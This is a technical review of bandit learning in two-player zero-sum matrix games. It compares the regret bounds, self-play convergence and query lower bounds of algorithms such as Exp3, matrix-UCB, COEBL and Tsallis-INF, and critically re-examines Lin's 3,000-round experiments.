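Exp3 has a Nash regret of order √(KT log K), which does not depend on how many strategies the opponent has. It only needs estimates of how well each of its own K strategies does against the opponent's actual play. Matrix-UCB keeps K² estimates, one for each cell of the payoff matrix, and can lose payoff at every cell where its estimate is too high. Ito and colleagues (2026) point out that Matrix-UCB's proven bound is worse than that of a standard adversarial bandit algorithm.

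The difference is large even for moderate K. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a player cannot lose more than 1 per round relative to V, so a regret bound is uninformative until it is below T. With K = 256, Exp3's bound falls below T after about 10,000 rounds and matrix-UCB's after about 12 million. Matrix-UCB must also store K² means and solve a linear program of that size in every round, while Exp3 stores only K weights.

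A factor of K² is an overestimate when the opponent already plays well. If the opponent in BIGGERNUMBER always plays all-ones, only one column of the matrix comes up. Every other string loses 1 in that column, and matrix-UCB stops trying a string once its bonus there falls to about 1, after about B² visits. For K = 256 and T = 100,000, B² is about 70, so the player makes roughly 18,000 wrong choices before it settles on all-ones. The number of wrong choices is proportional to K, apart from a logarithmic factor.

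A hostile opponent can make learning much slower by spreading its wins over many columns, so that no single cell gets enough visits to rule out a string. In BIGGERNUMBER, the row player loses in K(K − 1)/2 cells, or 32,640 for K = 256. At 70 visits each, the opponent could keep winning for more than two million rounds.

### Thompson sampling and K-learning

Thompson sampling is a Bayesian alternative to adding bonuses. The player starts with a prior distribution over matrices and updates it after each payoff. In every round it draws one matrix at random from the updated distribution and plays the optimal strategy for that matrix. This works well in ordinary bandit problems, but O'Donoghue and colleagues give a 2 × 2 game in which an informed opponent can exploit it forever:

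| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | r | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The row player knows every entry except r, which it believes is equally likely to be 1 or −1. In fact r is 1, so the equilibrium is row 1 against column 2, with value 0. The column player knows this and always plays column 2.

If the row player draws r = 1, it plays row 1. If it draws r = −1, its optimal strategy is to play each row half the time. It therefore plays row 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time. Because the opponent never plays column 1, the row player never learns r, so it keeps losing an average of 1/4 per round.

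Matrix-UCB avoids this loss because its estimates for the unseen column stay high. Only column 2 limits its guaranteed payoff, and row 1 is the better reply to that column.

O'Donoghue and colleagues note that their example does not rule out good behaviour in self-play. If the column player also used Thompson sampling with the same prior, it would play column 1 a quarter of the time. If the players drew their matrices independently, they would then reach the unknown cell in 3 rounds out of 16 and would soon learn r.

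K-learning (the K stands for "knowledge") is an optimistic Bayesian algorithm. It values each strategy by the logarithm of the expected exponential of its payoff, which is never less than the expected payoff and increases with uncertainty. It chooses the degree of optimism and the least favourable opponent strategy by convex optimisation, then plays each of its own strategies with probability proportional to the exponential of that strategy's value. In the example above, K-learning always plays row 1. Its Nash regret, averaged over matrices drawn from the prior, is at most 2√(K²T ln K (1 + ln T)), so this bound also depends on K².

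### COEBL

Co-Evolutionary Bandit Learning (COEBL) describes a similar procedure in the language of evolutionary algorithms. Lin starts with the uniform strategy and a visit count of zero for every cell of the payoff matrix. Each round then goes as follows.

1. **Mutation.** For every cell, add a random number to the mean payoff seen so far. The random number has a normal distribution with mean √(c ln(2K²T²)/(N + 1)) and standard deviation 1/N, where N is the visit count as in matrix-UCB and c is a constant.
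2. **New candidate.** Solve a linear program to find the strategy x′ with the highest guaranteed payoff in the mutated matrix.
3. **Selection.** Compare x′ with the previous round's strategy by their guaranteed payoffs in the mutated matrix. Switch to x′ if it is strictly better, and otherwise keep the old strategy.
4. **Play.** Draw a move from the chosen strategy, and update the cell that comes up.

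COEBL's selection step has practically no effect. The linear program already finds the best strategy for the mutated matrix, so the old strategy can at most tie with it. Lin also notes in the proof that the old strategy is kept only while it is still optimal. Since every cell has continuous random noise, the probability that two different strategies tie for best is zero. COEBL is therefore essentially matrix-UCB with a different bonus and some added noise.

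The noise is also small compared with the bonus. Lin sets c = 8 for BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL. With K = 256 and T = 100,000, the bonus for an unvisited cell is then about 11.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After 100 visits, the bonus is 1.66 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The counterexample for Thompson sampling therefore does not apply. A Thompson player is often too pessimistic about an unknown cell, but COEBL would be too pessimistic only if the noise fell many standard deviations below its mean.

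After 100 visits, COEBL's bonus is about twice that of matrix-UCB, so COEBL needs about four times as many visits to rule out a bad strategy. This should make it slower in large games, but COEBL did better in Lin's experiments. The way the two algorithms handle ties may explain this. At the start, every entry in matrix-UCB's optimistic matrix is the same, so every strategy is optimal and the choice depends on the linear-programming software. COEBL's noise breaks these ties at random.

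Lin proves that if c ≥ 8 and T ≥ 2K², COEBL's Nash regret is at most 2√(2cK²T ln(2K²T²)), which is the same order as the bound for matrix-UCB. One step of the proof wrongly assumes that the noise averages out to zero. The player chooses its strategy after seeing the noise, so it tends to favour cells where the noise is positive. Fixing this changes only the constant, because with high probability the noise is no larger than the order of the bonus.

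The theorem is of little use for short runs. For K = 256, it requires at least 131,072 rounds. At 3,000 rounds, the length of Lin's simulations, the bound exceeds T for every K. For rock-paper-scissors, Lin also uses c = 2, which the theorem does not cover.

### Small games that force regret of order √T

Maiti and colleagues show that, for several standard approaches, better analysis cannot reduce the √T in these bounds to a power of log T. They use 2 × 2 games in which every relevant difference between payoffs is large.

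Hedge is exponential weighting for a player who sees what each of its strategies would have earned. In a game where row 1 pays 0.75 in column 1 and 0.25 in column 2, and row 2 pays 0 and 1, the value is 1/2 and the row player should choose row 1 two thirds of the time. If the column player chooses each column half the time, both rows earn 1/2 on average, so Hedge's updates don't favor the correct mixture over an equal one. The column player can then increase its probability of column 1 by 1/(100√T), which is too little for the row player to detect in T rounds. A row player who keeps using both rows equally loses a total of √T/400 relative to the game's value. Maiti and colleagues extend the argument to every algorithm that ignores which column the opponent played.

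Playing the equilibrium of the average matrix seen so far also fails, even if the player sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after each round. Maiti and colleagues use two matrices whose entries differ by about 1/√T, which is too little for the player to tell them apart in T rounds. Against an opponent who always plays a best response, the player's regret is of order √T in at least one of the two games.

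Their example for matrix-UCB has payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At equilibrium, each player chooses its first strategy a third of the time. For the first T/2 rounds, the opponent plays close to equilibrium, so the players visit the four cells in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 4 and the cells' bonuses are unequal. This distorts the mixture that matrix-UCB computes, making its probability of row 1 about B/√T too low, or 0.326 instead of 0.333 at T = 1,000,000. The opponent then switches to its best response and gains about 0.005 per round. The bonuses change so slowly that matrix-UCB stays exploitable for a constant fraction of the remaining rounds, and its regret is of order √(T log T).

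This happens even without payoff noise, but matrix-UCB still converges in this example, with its error shrinking in proportion to √(log T / T). The example depends on the equilibrium being mixed. A small error in the estimates slightly changes the best mixture, but it does not change the best choice when one pure strategy is better than the others by a clear margin, as in BIGGERNUMBER.

### Logarithmic regret against any opponent

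Ito and colleagues (2026) measure regret as the gap between a player's earnings and v\*, the highest payoff that a single pure strategy can guarantee. If the game has a pure equilibrium, v\* equals V and this gap is ordinary Nash regret. Otherwise v\* is a weak benchmark. In rock-paper-scissors it is −1, so a player who loses every round has no regret.

Their proof that Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret against any opponent applies to games with a strict pure equilibrium. If the opponent departs from its equilibrium column C times, this can mislead the player, but it adds only about √C to the bound on the player's regret relative to the equilibrium row. In each departure, that row also earns at least a fixed amount more than V. The total gain grows at least in proportion to C, so the opponent cannot benefit from many departures.

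This argument fails if the pure equilibrium is not strict. In one such game, row 2 loses 1 against column 2 and every other payoff is 0. If the opponent plays column 2 with probability 1/√T, a player who sees only noisy payoffs cannot reliably tell which row is worse, and can lose an amount of order √T. A player who also sees the opponent's moves can look at the payoffs from column 2 separately and quickly learn which row is worse.

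For players who see the opponent's moves, Ito and colleagues propose Maximin-UCB, which builds an optimistic matrix as matrix-UCB does but plays the best *pure* strategy for it. Its regret bound is of order log T times the sum of 1/(v\* − A(i, j)) over all cells that pay less than v\*. In BIGGERNUMBER this sum equals the number of losing cells, K(K − 1)/2. The Tsallis-INF bound for the same game grows only in proportion to K, even though Tsallis-INF does not use the opponent's moves. For K = 256, DIAGONAL has 26,333 losing cells and BIGGERNUMBER has 32,640, so the Maximin-UCB bound is about a fifth lower in DIAGONAL.

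Neither algorithm has the better bound in every game. If row 1 has payoffs 0 and a small ε, and row 2 has payoffs −1 and 1, the bound for Maximin-UCB is of order log T, while the bound for Tsallis-INF is of order log T / ε.

O'Donoghue and colleagues had conjectured that no algorithm could achieve logarithmic Nash regret in general against all opponents, even with constants that depend on the game. In September 2026, *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* proved a bound that is larger than logarithmic by only one logarithmic factor. If the player sees the opponent's moves, the paper's algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing (OPB), has a Nash regret of at most C(A) · log²(eT) after T rounds of any finite game A, where C(A) is a constant that depends on the game. Maiti and colleagues had proved a similar bound for 2 × 2 games, and for larger games if the player sees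 a noisy copy of the whole matrix in every round.

OPB assigns every cell the maximum payoff of 1 until that cell has enough visits. It then finds a strategy near the middle of the set of nearly optimal ones and adjusts it slightly after each of the opponent's moves. To exploit an error in the estimates, an opponent has to keep playing the columns where the error matters. This either provides the data to correct the error or makes the opponent's play so unbalanced that OPB gains more than it loses.

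### How the constant may grow with K

The theorem only states that C(A) is finite. Several parts of the proof suggest that it could be enormous for large K.

OPB uses a cell's mean only after about 2ℓ² visits to that cell, where ℓ = ln(64K²(H + 1)⁴) and H is the planned length of the current run. It begins with a run of 2 rounds, squares the length each time and discards its data between runs. For K = 256, a cell needs 7,107 visits in the run of 65,536 rounds, so at most nine of the 65,536 cells can qualify. The next run lasts 4.3 billion rounds. The proof allows for a loss of up to 4K²ℓ² while OPB collects these visits, and for a number of re-estimates proportional to K² log H.

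OPB's thresholds for identifying the relevant columns are a much bigger problem. At an optimal strategy, some columns have a payoff of exactly V, and OPB has to recognise them by checking that their estimated margin above V is below a threshold of at most 1/(2K). Even with perfect estimates, a safety allowance in the algorithm can make that margin 2/√ℓ. The proof therefore works only if ℓ is at least 16K², which requires H to be at least about e^(4K²), or about 10¹⁵ rounds for K = 3. For shorter runs, the proof uses the trivial bound of 2 per round and includes the result in C(A). The constant from the proof is therefore at least of order e^(4K²), ignoring smaller factors, and with K = 2^n the exponent grows as 4^n.

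This is only an upper bound on regret, and OPB may do much better in practice. In some games the constant must grow at least in proportion to K, because ordinary bandit problems with K machines are a special case. Tsallis-INF achieves growth proportional to K in BIGGERNUMBER. It is unclear whether any algorithm can combine a power of log T with a polynomial dependence on K in all well-behaved games. Maiti and colleagues' method for larger games has to estimate determinants, so its bound can grow exponentially with the number of strategies used at equilibrium. They suggest that this dependence could be improved for well-conditioned matrices, and their experiments with up to 100 strategies showed no exponential growth.

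### Why low Nash regret does not imply convergence in self-play

Maximin-UCB provides a simple counterexample. Suppose two copies play BIGGERNUMBER without payoff noise and break ties in the same way, for example by choosing the lowest number. They begin with the same information, so they choose the same string and draw. Their data therefore remain identical, and they choose the same string as each other in every later round. They stay on the diagonal of the matrix, where every payoff is 0.

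As a string's bonus shrinks, both players switch to another string with fewer visits. In the long run they cycle through all K strings and choose each equally often. Neither player ever wins or loses, so Nash regret is exactly 0, and the logarithmic bound against every opponent still holds. But the strategies in play never settle on all-ones, and the average strategies approach the uniform distribution, whose duality gap is nearly 2.

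Payoff noise or random tie-breaking would end this deadlock, because the players would start to choose different strings. Matrix-UCB also escapes it. Once every string has tied with itself twice, the algorithm's optimal strategy is a mixture, and two copies that sample from it independently soon play different strings against each other. However, neither O'Donoghue and colleagues nor Lin proves that their algorithms converge in self-play.

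External regret cannot fill this gap, because matrix-UCB's external regret can grow in proportion to T. For example, against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays scissors too often, matrix-UCB learns the equilibrium strategy and earns 0 per round, while always playing rock would earn more.

Matrix-UCB has no check on the cells that neither player visits. Its guaranteed payoff holds only in its optimistic matrix, and the true payoff could be much lower in a column that the other player avoids. A modified algorithm could prevent this by using both players' matrices. Let U be the row player's optimistic matrix and L the column player's, so that L ≤ A ≤ U in every cell. Suppose the players use a pair of strategies (x, y) in which x is a best reply to y under U, and y is a best reply to x under L. Then no row has a higher true payoff against y than x has in U, and no column can reduce x's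 true payoff below what x gets against y in L. The duality gap is therefore at most the expected difference between U and L in the cell that the players visit.

These differences shrink with each visit, so the counting argument from the matrix-UCB proof shows that the gap, averaged over all rounds, falls to ε after about K²/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithms. The players would have to find an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs do not sum to zero, so the usual linear program would not be enough. The bound would also quadruple with each extra bit, whereas the K/ε² bound for Zhang's last-iterate algorithm, which also uses observed moves, only doubles.

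## Simulations of self-play with 3 to 256 pure strategies

There is no proof that matrix-UCB or COEBL converges in self-play, so the evidence comes from simulations. Both algorithms approach equilibrium quickly in rock-paper-scissors. Lin found that neither did in games with 32 to 128 strategies, but those runs lasted only 3,000 rounds, and by a rough estimate COEBL would have needed tens of thousands. Two copies of Tsallis-INF found the equilibrium of a game with 256 strategies when given more than a million rounds.

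### Rock-paper-scissors

O'Donoghue and colleagues ran each algorithm against a copy of itself for 1,000 rounds and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. They added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every payoff. The matrix has nine cells, so each run had about 111 rounds per cell.

Matrix-UCB and K-learning had low absolute regret, and the KL divergence of their strategies from equilibrium fell fairly quickly. Thompson sampling also did well in self-play, although an informed opponent exploited it badly in a separate test. Exp3's absolute regret, by contrast, grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and its KL divergence levelled off well above zero. The two copies of Exp3 circled the equilibrium together, each winning for a while and then losing.

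More rounds would probably not have helped Exp3, since exponential weighting tends to circle in this game even without noise. But when O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced the second copy with an opponent who always played a best response, Exp3 did slowly approach a probability of one third for each move. Its regret bound also holds against that opponent, and the equilibrium strategy is the only one that does not lose to a best response.

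Lin repeated the self-play test with 3,000 rounds and 50 seeds, and added COEBL and the Exp3-IX variant of Cai and colleagues. Exp3 again moved away from equilibrium. COEBL and matrix-UCB converged fastest, and the Exp3-IX variant converged much more slowly.

Matrix-UCB, K-learning and COEBL record the opponent's moves, while Exp3 and its variant use only their own payoffs, which puts the two Exp3 algorithms at a disadvantage in a game with a mixed equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues proved that players who see only payoffs cannot converge faster than t^(−1/4), which is 0.14 after 3,000 rounds if constants are ignored. The rate of Hait and colleagues for players who observe the opponent's moves is t^(−1/2), or 0.02 on the same basis. Some of the lead that COEBL and matrix-UCB have over the Exp3-IX variant may therefore come from the extra information rather than from optimism.

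### Lin's experiments with 4 to 128 strategies

For BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL, Lin used strings of n = 2 to 7 bits, which gives K = 4 to 128 strategies. Lin kept the number of rounds, number of seeds and noise from the rock-paper-scissors test, but raised COEBL's constant c, which controls the size of its optimistic bonus, from 2 to 8. Exp3 had the same settings as in the earlier paper, with an exploration rate of √(K ln K / t) in round t. Lin reimplemented all the baselines because earlier authors had not released their code.

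In self-play, COEBL reached the equilibrium of DIAGONAL for n = 2 and 3, and the equilibrium of BIGGERNUMBER for n = 2, 3 and 4. The three baselines did not converge in either game for any n, even with only four strategies. For n = 5 and above, no algorithm converged in either game.

COEBL succeeded at n = 4 only in BIGGERNUMBER, which is surprising because all-ones has a larger early lead over the next best string in DIAGONAL. One possible reason is that DIAGONAL has more close rivals to 1111. At n = 4, each of its four strings with three 1-bits loses only to 1111, while in BIGGERNUMBER only 1110 does. An optimistic player has to lose to 1111 many times before it gives up such a string, so having more of them could slow it down. Lin does not test this explanation.

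Lin also had each baseline play against COEBL. The table gives each baseline's Nash regret after 3,000 rounds, which equals its total loss to COEBL because both games have a value of 0.

| Baseline | DIAGONAL, n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | BIGGERNUMBER, n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 2,643 | 2,549 | 2,249 | 2,646 | 2,538 | 2,241 |
| Exp3-IX variant | 2,296 | 1,700 | 1,443 | 2,273 | 1,800 | 1,551 |
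| Matrix-UCB | 16 | 88 | 193 | 8 | 10 | 42 |

COEBL won every match, including those with larger n. Lin's text gives the range of losses in DIAGONAL as 16.2 to 389.8, which cannot be right for all three baselines. The lower figure is the matrix-UCB result for n = 2, so the range presumably covers only the matches against matrix-UCB. The range of 8.39 to 351.27 in BIGGERNUMBER presumably also covers only those matches.

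The losses of the two Exp3 algorithms shrink as n grows, although the game gets harder. This is probably because COEBL also takes longer to learn the larger games, and so wins less often.

COEBL's lead over matrix-UCB is tiny in the smallest games, with losses of 8 and 10. If these totals include the payoff noise, as Lin's formula does, the noise alone gives an average over 50 runs a standard error of √(3,000/50), or about 7.7. The difference would then be too small to show that either algorithm was better.

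One mixed match, matrix-UCB against COEBL, reached or came close to the equilibrium in DIAGONAL with n = 4, where COEBL in self-play did not converge. Lin calls this surprising and concludes that the choice of opponent affects convergence. Matrix-UCB and COEBL did not converge when matched for n = 5, 6 and 7.

### What 3,000 rounds can show

Lin concludes that COEBL, like the other algorithms, fails to converge as the number of strategies grows exponentially, and calls this a limitation of existing algorithms. But every run had the same length, while the number of matrix entries grew from 16 to 16,384. The calculations below are not in Lin's paper but follow from its settings.

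At n = 6 the matrix has 4,096 entries, so at least 1,096 of them never come up in 3,000 rounds. At n = 7 it has 16,384 entries, and more than 80% never come up. An algorithm that samples the whole matrix before deciding would not finish its first pass in either case. One such algorithm is the explore-then-commit method in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, which controls both players, plays every pair of moves k times, and then plays the pure equilibrium of the estimated matrix for the remaining rounds.

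The task is possible even with unvisited cells, because confirming that all-ones is an equilibrium only requires checking its own row and column, which together have 255 cells at n = 7. A program given the locations of these cells could visit each about 12 times in 3,000 rounds. The task is difficult because the learners don't have this information.

The regret theorem for COEBL is not useful for runs this short. Its condition T ≥ 2K² fails at n = 6 and 7, and even at n = 2 its bound is about 7,700. The lines marked "theoretical bound" in Lin's graphs are much lower because they show multiples of √(K²T), with constants such as 0.1 and 0.25 in place of the theorem's constant and logarithm. At n = 2, the lower of the two lines for DIAGONAL ends at 22. A regret curve that stays below such a line provides some evidence about how regret grows, but does not test the theorem's bound.

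#### Exp3 and its variant

Forced exploration limits how close the two Exp3 algorithms can get to all-ones by round 3,000. Even if all of Exp3's learned weight were on all-ones, each player would still be at a TV distance of 0.11 from it for K = 16 and 0.45 for K = 128. With 128 strategies, play is completely random for the first 621 rounds, and the random share falls to 5% only at about round 248,000.

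Entropy regularisation causes the limit for the Exp3-IX variant, which tracks a modified equilibrium. If the program converts payoffs to losses between 0 and 1, then in round 3,000 this equilibrium gives all-ones a probability of at most 84% at n = 2 and at most 11% at n = 7.

#### COEBL and matrix-UCB

One can estimate how long the two optimistic algorithms take to stop playing the wrong strings. A favourable case, ignoring noise, is a COEBL player whose opponent already plays all-ones in every round.

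1. Only the all-ones column of the matrix receives visits. The optimistic estimates in the other columns stay high, so COEBL plays whichever string has the highest mean payoff plus bonus in the all-ones column.
2. After N visits the bonus is b(N) = √(8 ln(2K²T²) / (N + 1)). All-ones draws, so its score after M visits is b(M). Every other string loses 1, so its score is b(N) − 1.
3. Each visit lowers a string's score, so COEBL keeps switching to the highest one and the scores stay roughly level. This means b(N) ≈ 1 + b(M).
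4. The visits to all K strings add up to T, which determines N and M.

For n = 4 and T = 3,000, the solution is about 99 visits to each of the 15 wrong strings. COEBL therefore makes wrong moves in almost 1,500 rounds, half of the run. Based on how N grows with M, its probability of making a wrong move is still about 20% in round 3,000. For n = 5, it makes wrong moves in about 2,400 of the 3,000 rounds, and its final error rate is 59%.

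The same calculation works for matrix-UCB with a 2 in place of the 8 in the bonus. The table lists the results and the limits for the two Exp3 algorithms. Each figure is the TV distance of one player from all-ones in round 3,000.

| n | K | Exp3: minimum from forced exploration | Exp3-IX variant: minimum at its target | COEBL: estimate | Matrix-UCB: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
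| 3 | 8 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The COEBL column fits what Lin observed in self-play. The estimated distance is small for n = 2 and 3, intermediate for n = 4, where COEBL converged in one game but not the other, and large from n = 5 on. COEBL's failure in the larger games is therefore about what one would expect if it converges but needs more time. With 100,000 rounds at n = 7, the same calculation gives a distance of about 0.02 instead of 0.97. Convergence would probably take longer in real self-play because the opponent is also still learning.

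Lin reports that two copies of Matrix-UCB failed to converge even with four strategies. A lack of rounds does not explain this, because against a good opponent the algorithm should need only about 94 wrong moves at n = 2 and about 520 at n = 4, well within a run of 3,000 rounds. The way the two copies interact might explain it, such as how they break ties when several strategies look equally good, but nobody has established the cause. The failure is not a general feature of Matrix-UCB in self-play, since it converges in rock-paper-scissors in both papers.

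#### A conflict with the head-to-head results

The estimates don't match Lin's results for matches between the two optimistic algorithms. Matrix-UCB loses to COEBL narrowly at n = 2, and by 42 and 193 at n = 4. By the estimates, matrix-UCB should win, because COEBL's larger bonus makes it try each wrong string about three times as often. At n = 2, COEBL should make about 300 wrong moves and matrix-UCB about 94, so matrix-UCB should win by about 200. At n = 4, it should win by more than 900.

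The calculation treats each player's opponent as fixed, so it leaves out the early rounds in which both are learning. Those rounds seem unlikely to reverse such a large advantage at n = 4, but checking that would take a simulation. The experiments may also have used settings that differ from the printed ones. If COEBL's real bonus was smaller, the estimates in the table are too pessimistic for it, and its failure for n ≥ 5 needs a different explanation. The match between COEBL's column and its self-play results is therefore suggestive at best.

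The result for matrix-UCB against COEBL in DIAGONAL with n = 4 is easier to reconcile with the estimates. Matrix-UCB explores less than COEBL, so replacing one copy of COEBL with it should bring the pair closer to equilibrium, and the pair did get closer.

### Problems with the baselines

Exp3 appears to have learned to avoid the best string, all-ones, when playing COEBL at n = 2. Its loss of 2,643, or 0.88 per round, is too large to be explained by slow learning. A player who picked one of the four strings at random in every round would lose at most three rounds in four, for an expected total of 2,250. Because all-ones never loses, Exp3 can have played it in at most 12% of rounds, less than half as often as a random player would.

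This is very different from what the theory predicts. The regret bound for Exp3 is proportional to √(KT ln K), which is about 129 here. With the constant for payoffs between −1 and 1, the original analysis gives a bound of about 670 on external regret. Nash regret is never larger than external regret, so the bound also applies to Nash regret. The observed loss is about four times this bound. The bound also implies that when two copies play each other at n = 2, the summed TV distance of their expected average strategies should be at most 0.45 after 3,000 rounds, out of a possible 2.

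The experiment's payoffs violate an assumption behind this bound. Lin's pseudocode for Exp3 assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the games' payoffs are −1, 0 or 1 plus Gaussian noise. If Exp3 received these payoffs unchanged, about two thirds of its wins and draws and 86% of its losses fell outside that range, and the proof no longer applies.

But it is unclear whether this would make Exp3 prefer losing strings. Its importance-weighted estimates are correct on average whatever the range, so payoffs outside the range mainly make the estimates noisier. O'Donoghue and colleagues used the same noise and settings in rock-paper-scissors, and Exp3 approached equilibrium against a best-response opponent. In Ito and colleagues' self-play test on a 2 × 2 game, where every payoff was −1 or 1, Exp3's regret grew at close to the predicted rate of √T.

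Lin's pseudocode for the Exp3-IX variant has a separate problem. It shifts probability towards moves for which the number received from the game matrix is low. This is correct if the number is a loss, as it is for the minimizing player in the original paper by Cai and colleagues, but Lin presents the pseudocode as the algorithm for the row player, who maximizes payoff. If the program used those payoffs without converting them to losses, the player would learn to favor moves with low payoffs.

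The reversed sign in the variant's printed update may be only a slip in the write-up. At n = 2 the variant lost 2,296 and 2,273 in the two games, slightly more than a random player's maximum expected loss. A reversed sign could make a player do worse than random, but so could other mistakes. It also would not explain why Exp3 lost even more, since the printed update for Exp3 has the correct sign. Lin's paper links to the source code, so checking the program and rerunning it with payoffs in the required range could reveal the cause.

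Until someone does that, the large wins over Exp3 and its variant are little evidence of how good COEBL is. These wins also make it unsafe to treat the two baselines' failures in self-play as evidence about the algorithms themselves, particularly at n = 2 and 3, where Exp3's forced exploration still allows it to get close to all-ones.

Matrix-UCB is the more useful comparison, since it receives the same information as COEBL and loses to it by plausible amounts. Lin credits COEBL's advantage to the randomness in its optimism. But COEBL differs from matrix-UCB in both its random noise and its larger bonus. Separating their effects would require running matrix-UCB with the larger bonus, or COEBL without the noise.

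Thompson sampling would also have been a useful baseline, since it randomises its estimates without adding a bonus. Lin left it out, saying that matrix-UCB had proved superior in the earlier experiments, but in rock-paper-scissors Thompson sampling did badly only against a best-response opponent.

### A game with 256 strategies and millions of rounds

Ito and colleagues tested two copies of Tsallis-INF on a game with 256 strategies per player, twice as many as in Lin's largest games. The matrix, a difficult example from earlier work by Maiti and colleagues, has a pure equilibrium with value 0 in its top-left entry. A player who switches alone from the equilibrium to the second strategy loses 2δ, and one who switches to any of the other 254 loses 0.2. If δ is very small, the second strategy is almost as good as the first, so it takes many rounds to tell them apart.

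They ran 512 trials for each value of δ. The length of each run depended on the difficulty of the game, as measured by

OPT = 1/(2δ²) + 254/(2 · 0.1²)

OPT is the best possible order, ignoring logarithms, for the number of rounds that a program controlling both players needs to identify the equilibrium. Its second term alone is 12,700, so every run, at 128 · OPT rounds, lasted at least 1.6 million rounds. For δ = 0.005, runs lasted 4.2 million rounds.

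A trial counted as a success if each player's most frequent move was its equilibrium move. Tsallis-INF identified the equilibrium, and the number of rounds it needed depended on δ roughly as the theory predicts. The theory also predicted that the trend relative to OPT would reverse at δ = 0.1/17, or about 0.006. Among the values Ito and colleagues tried, it reversed at 0.005.

Bandit self-play can therefore succeed in a game with 256 unstructured strategies, even when the players see only their own payoffs. But this is a weaker success than the one Lin looked for, because the players' current strategies can be far from equilibrium in total variation distance even when their most frequent moves are correct.

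The difference in run length is also smaller once the size of the losses is taken into account. Ito's shortest possible run is more than 500 times as long as Lin's, but a wrong move against the equilibrium strategy loses at most 0.2 in Ito's game and 1 in BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL, and larger losses are easier to detect. For either of Lin's games at n = 7, the corresponding value of OPT is 2 · 127 = 254, so a run comparable to Ito's, of 128 · OPT rounds, would last about 32,500 rounds, or about 11 times as long as Lin's.

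Neither team ran Tsallis-INF on BIGGERNUMBER or DIAGONAL, and Lin did not run COEBL for longer than 3,000 rounds. A run of 100,000 rounds at n = 7 would be a good test of whether COEBL is only slow. If the estimate above is roughly right, COEBL's distance from equilibrium should fall close to zero. If the distance stayed near its maximum, the algorithm would have a problem that more rounds do not solve. Each player solves a linear program with 128 strategies in every round, so the run would require solving 200,000 linear programs.

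## Lower bounds that hold for every algorithm in large unstructured games

A longer run could settle whether COEBL converges with 128 strategies, but for every algorithm there are games in which the number of rounds needed grows with K. With no restrictions on the payoff matrix, a learner must try a large share of its K strategies in some games, even without noise. A routine that computes best responses instantly reduces the work to about √K steps, which is still exponential in n when K = 2^n.

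### A hidden row

An algorithm must find the value of a game whose K × K payoff matrix either contains only zeros, or has one row of ones in an unknown position and zeros everywhere else. The value is 0 if every entry is zero, and 1 if there is a row of ones, because the row player can always play that row. The algorithm may look up any entry without noise.

All entries in a row are equal, so K lookups, one per row, are always enough to answer the question. No algorithm can do much better. Suppose an algorithm looks at at most m rows and is correct with probability at least two thirds in both cases.

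1. On the all-zero matrix, it answers 0 with probability at least 2/3.
2. Now put the row of ones in a random position. The chance that the algorithm looks there is at most m/K. If it doesn't, it sees only zeros and behaves exactly as before.
3. It therefore wrongly answers 0 with probability at least 2/3 − m/K. This can be at most 1/3, so m is at least K/3.

That is about 350,000 lookups at n = 20 and 370 billion at n = 40.

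Each round of bandit play reveals one entry, so the bound also applies to the number of rounds, even if one program controls both players. If the row player gives the row of ones probability a, the duality gap is 1 − a, so even a rough equilibrium with a gap of 1/2 requires finding that row. The √(K/T) limit for bandit self-play came from an advantage too small to detect through noise. Here the good row is better by the full range of the payoffs, and the only difficulty is finding it.

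Hazan and Koren (2015) call the order-K lower bound folklore in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, known algorithms match this bound by approximating an equilibrium in about K/ε² steps, although the matrix has K² entries.

Finding an exact equilibrium can take more lookups. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria*, cite a proof by Fearnley and Savani that some matrices require about K² lookups to find even one. In those matrices the equilibrium uses every row and column. If the equilibria use at most k strategies per player, Maiti and colleagues can find all of them with about K · k⁵ lookups, ignoring logarithmic factors. For rock-paper-scissors hidden inside a much larger game, k⁵ is 243, so the number of lookups grows roughly in proportion to K. They also prove that some matrices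 require at least (K − 1)(k + 1)/2 lookups.

### Adding a best-response oracle

In many large games, a player who knows the opponent's mixed strategy can compute a good reply without going through all K options. Hazan and Koren model this with an oracle that takes a mixed strategy, written as a list of pure strategies and their probabilities, and returns a best response in one step. Writing the list takes time proportional to its length. Their algorithms can also look up any payoff.

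The hidden row is now easy to find, because the oracle returns the row of ones, if there is one, as the row player's best response to any column. Looking up one entry in that row then gives the value.

Hazan and Koren therefore use a harder game. Each n-bit string has a hidden whole-number score, and every string except the top one differs in a single bit from some string with a higher score. Each player picks a string. The row player receives 1 if its string scores at least as high as the column player's and 0 otherwise, except that when both pick the top string, it receives 3/4 if the top score is even and 1/4 if it is odd. (In the original, the row player minimizes; the payoffs here are reversed so that it maximizes.) Both players choosing the top string is a pure equilibrium, so the game's value is 3/4 or 1/4, and anyone who can approximate it to within less than 1/4 can tell whether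 the top score is even or odd.

The oracle gives little help because it can answer a query by checking only the strings on the submitted list and their neighbours, then returning the one with the highest score. This reply outscores every string on the list unless the list already contains the top string. In that case the reply is the top string itself, which is never worse than any other choice.

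Each string on a list therefore reveals at most n + 1 scores. David Aldous and Scott Aaronson had shown that every algorithm needs about 2^(n/2)/n² lookups on some set of scores to determine whether the top score is even or odd. Dividing by n + 1 gives a lower bound on running time of order √K/(log K)³.

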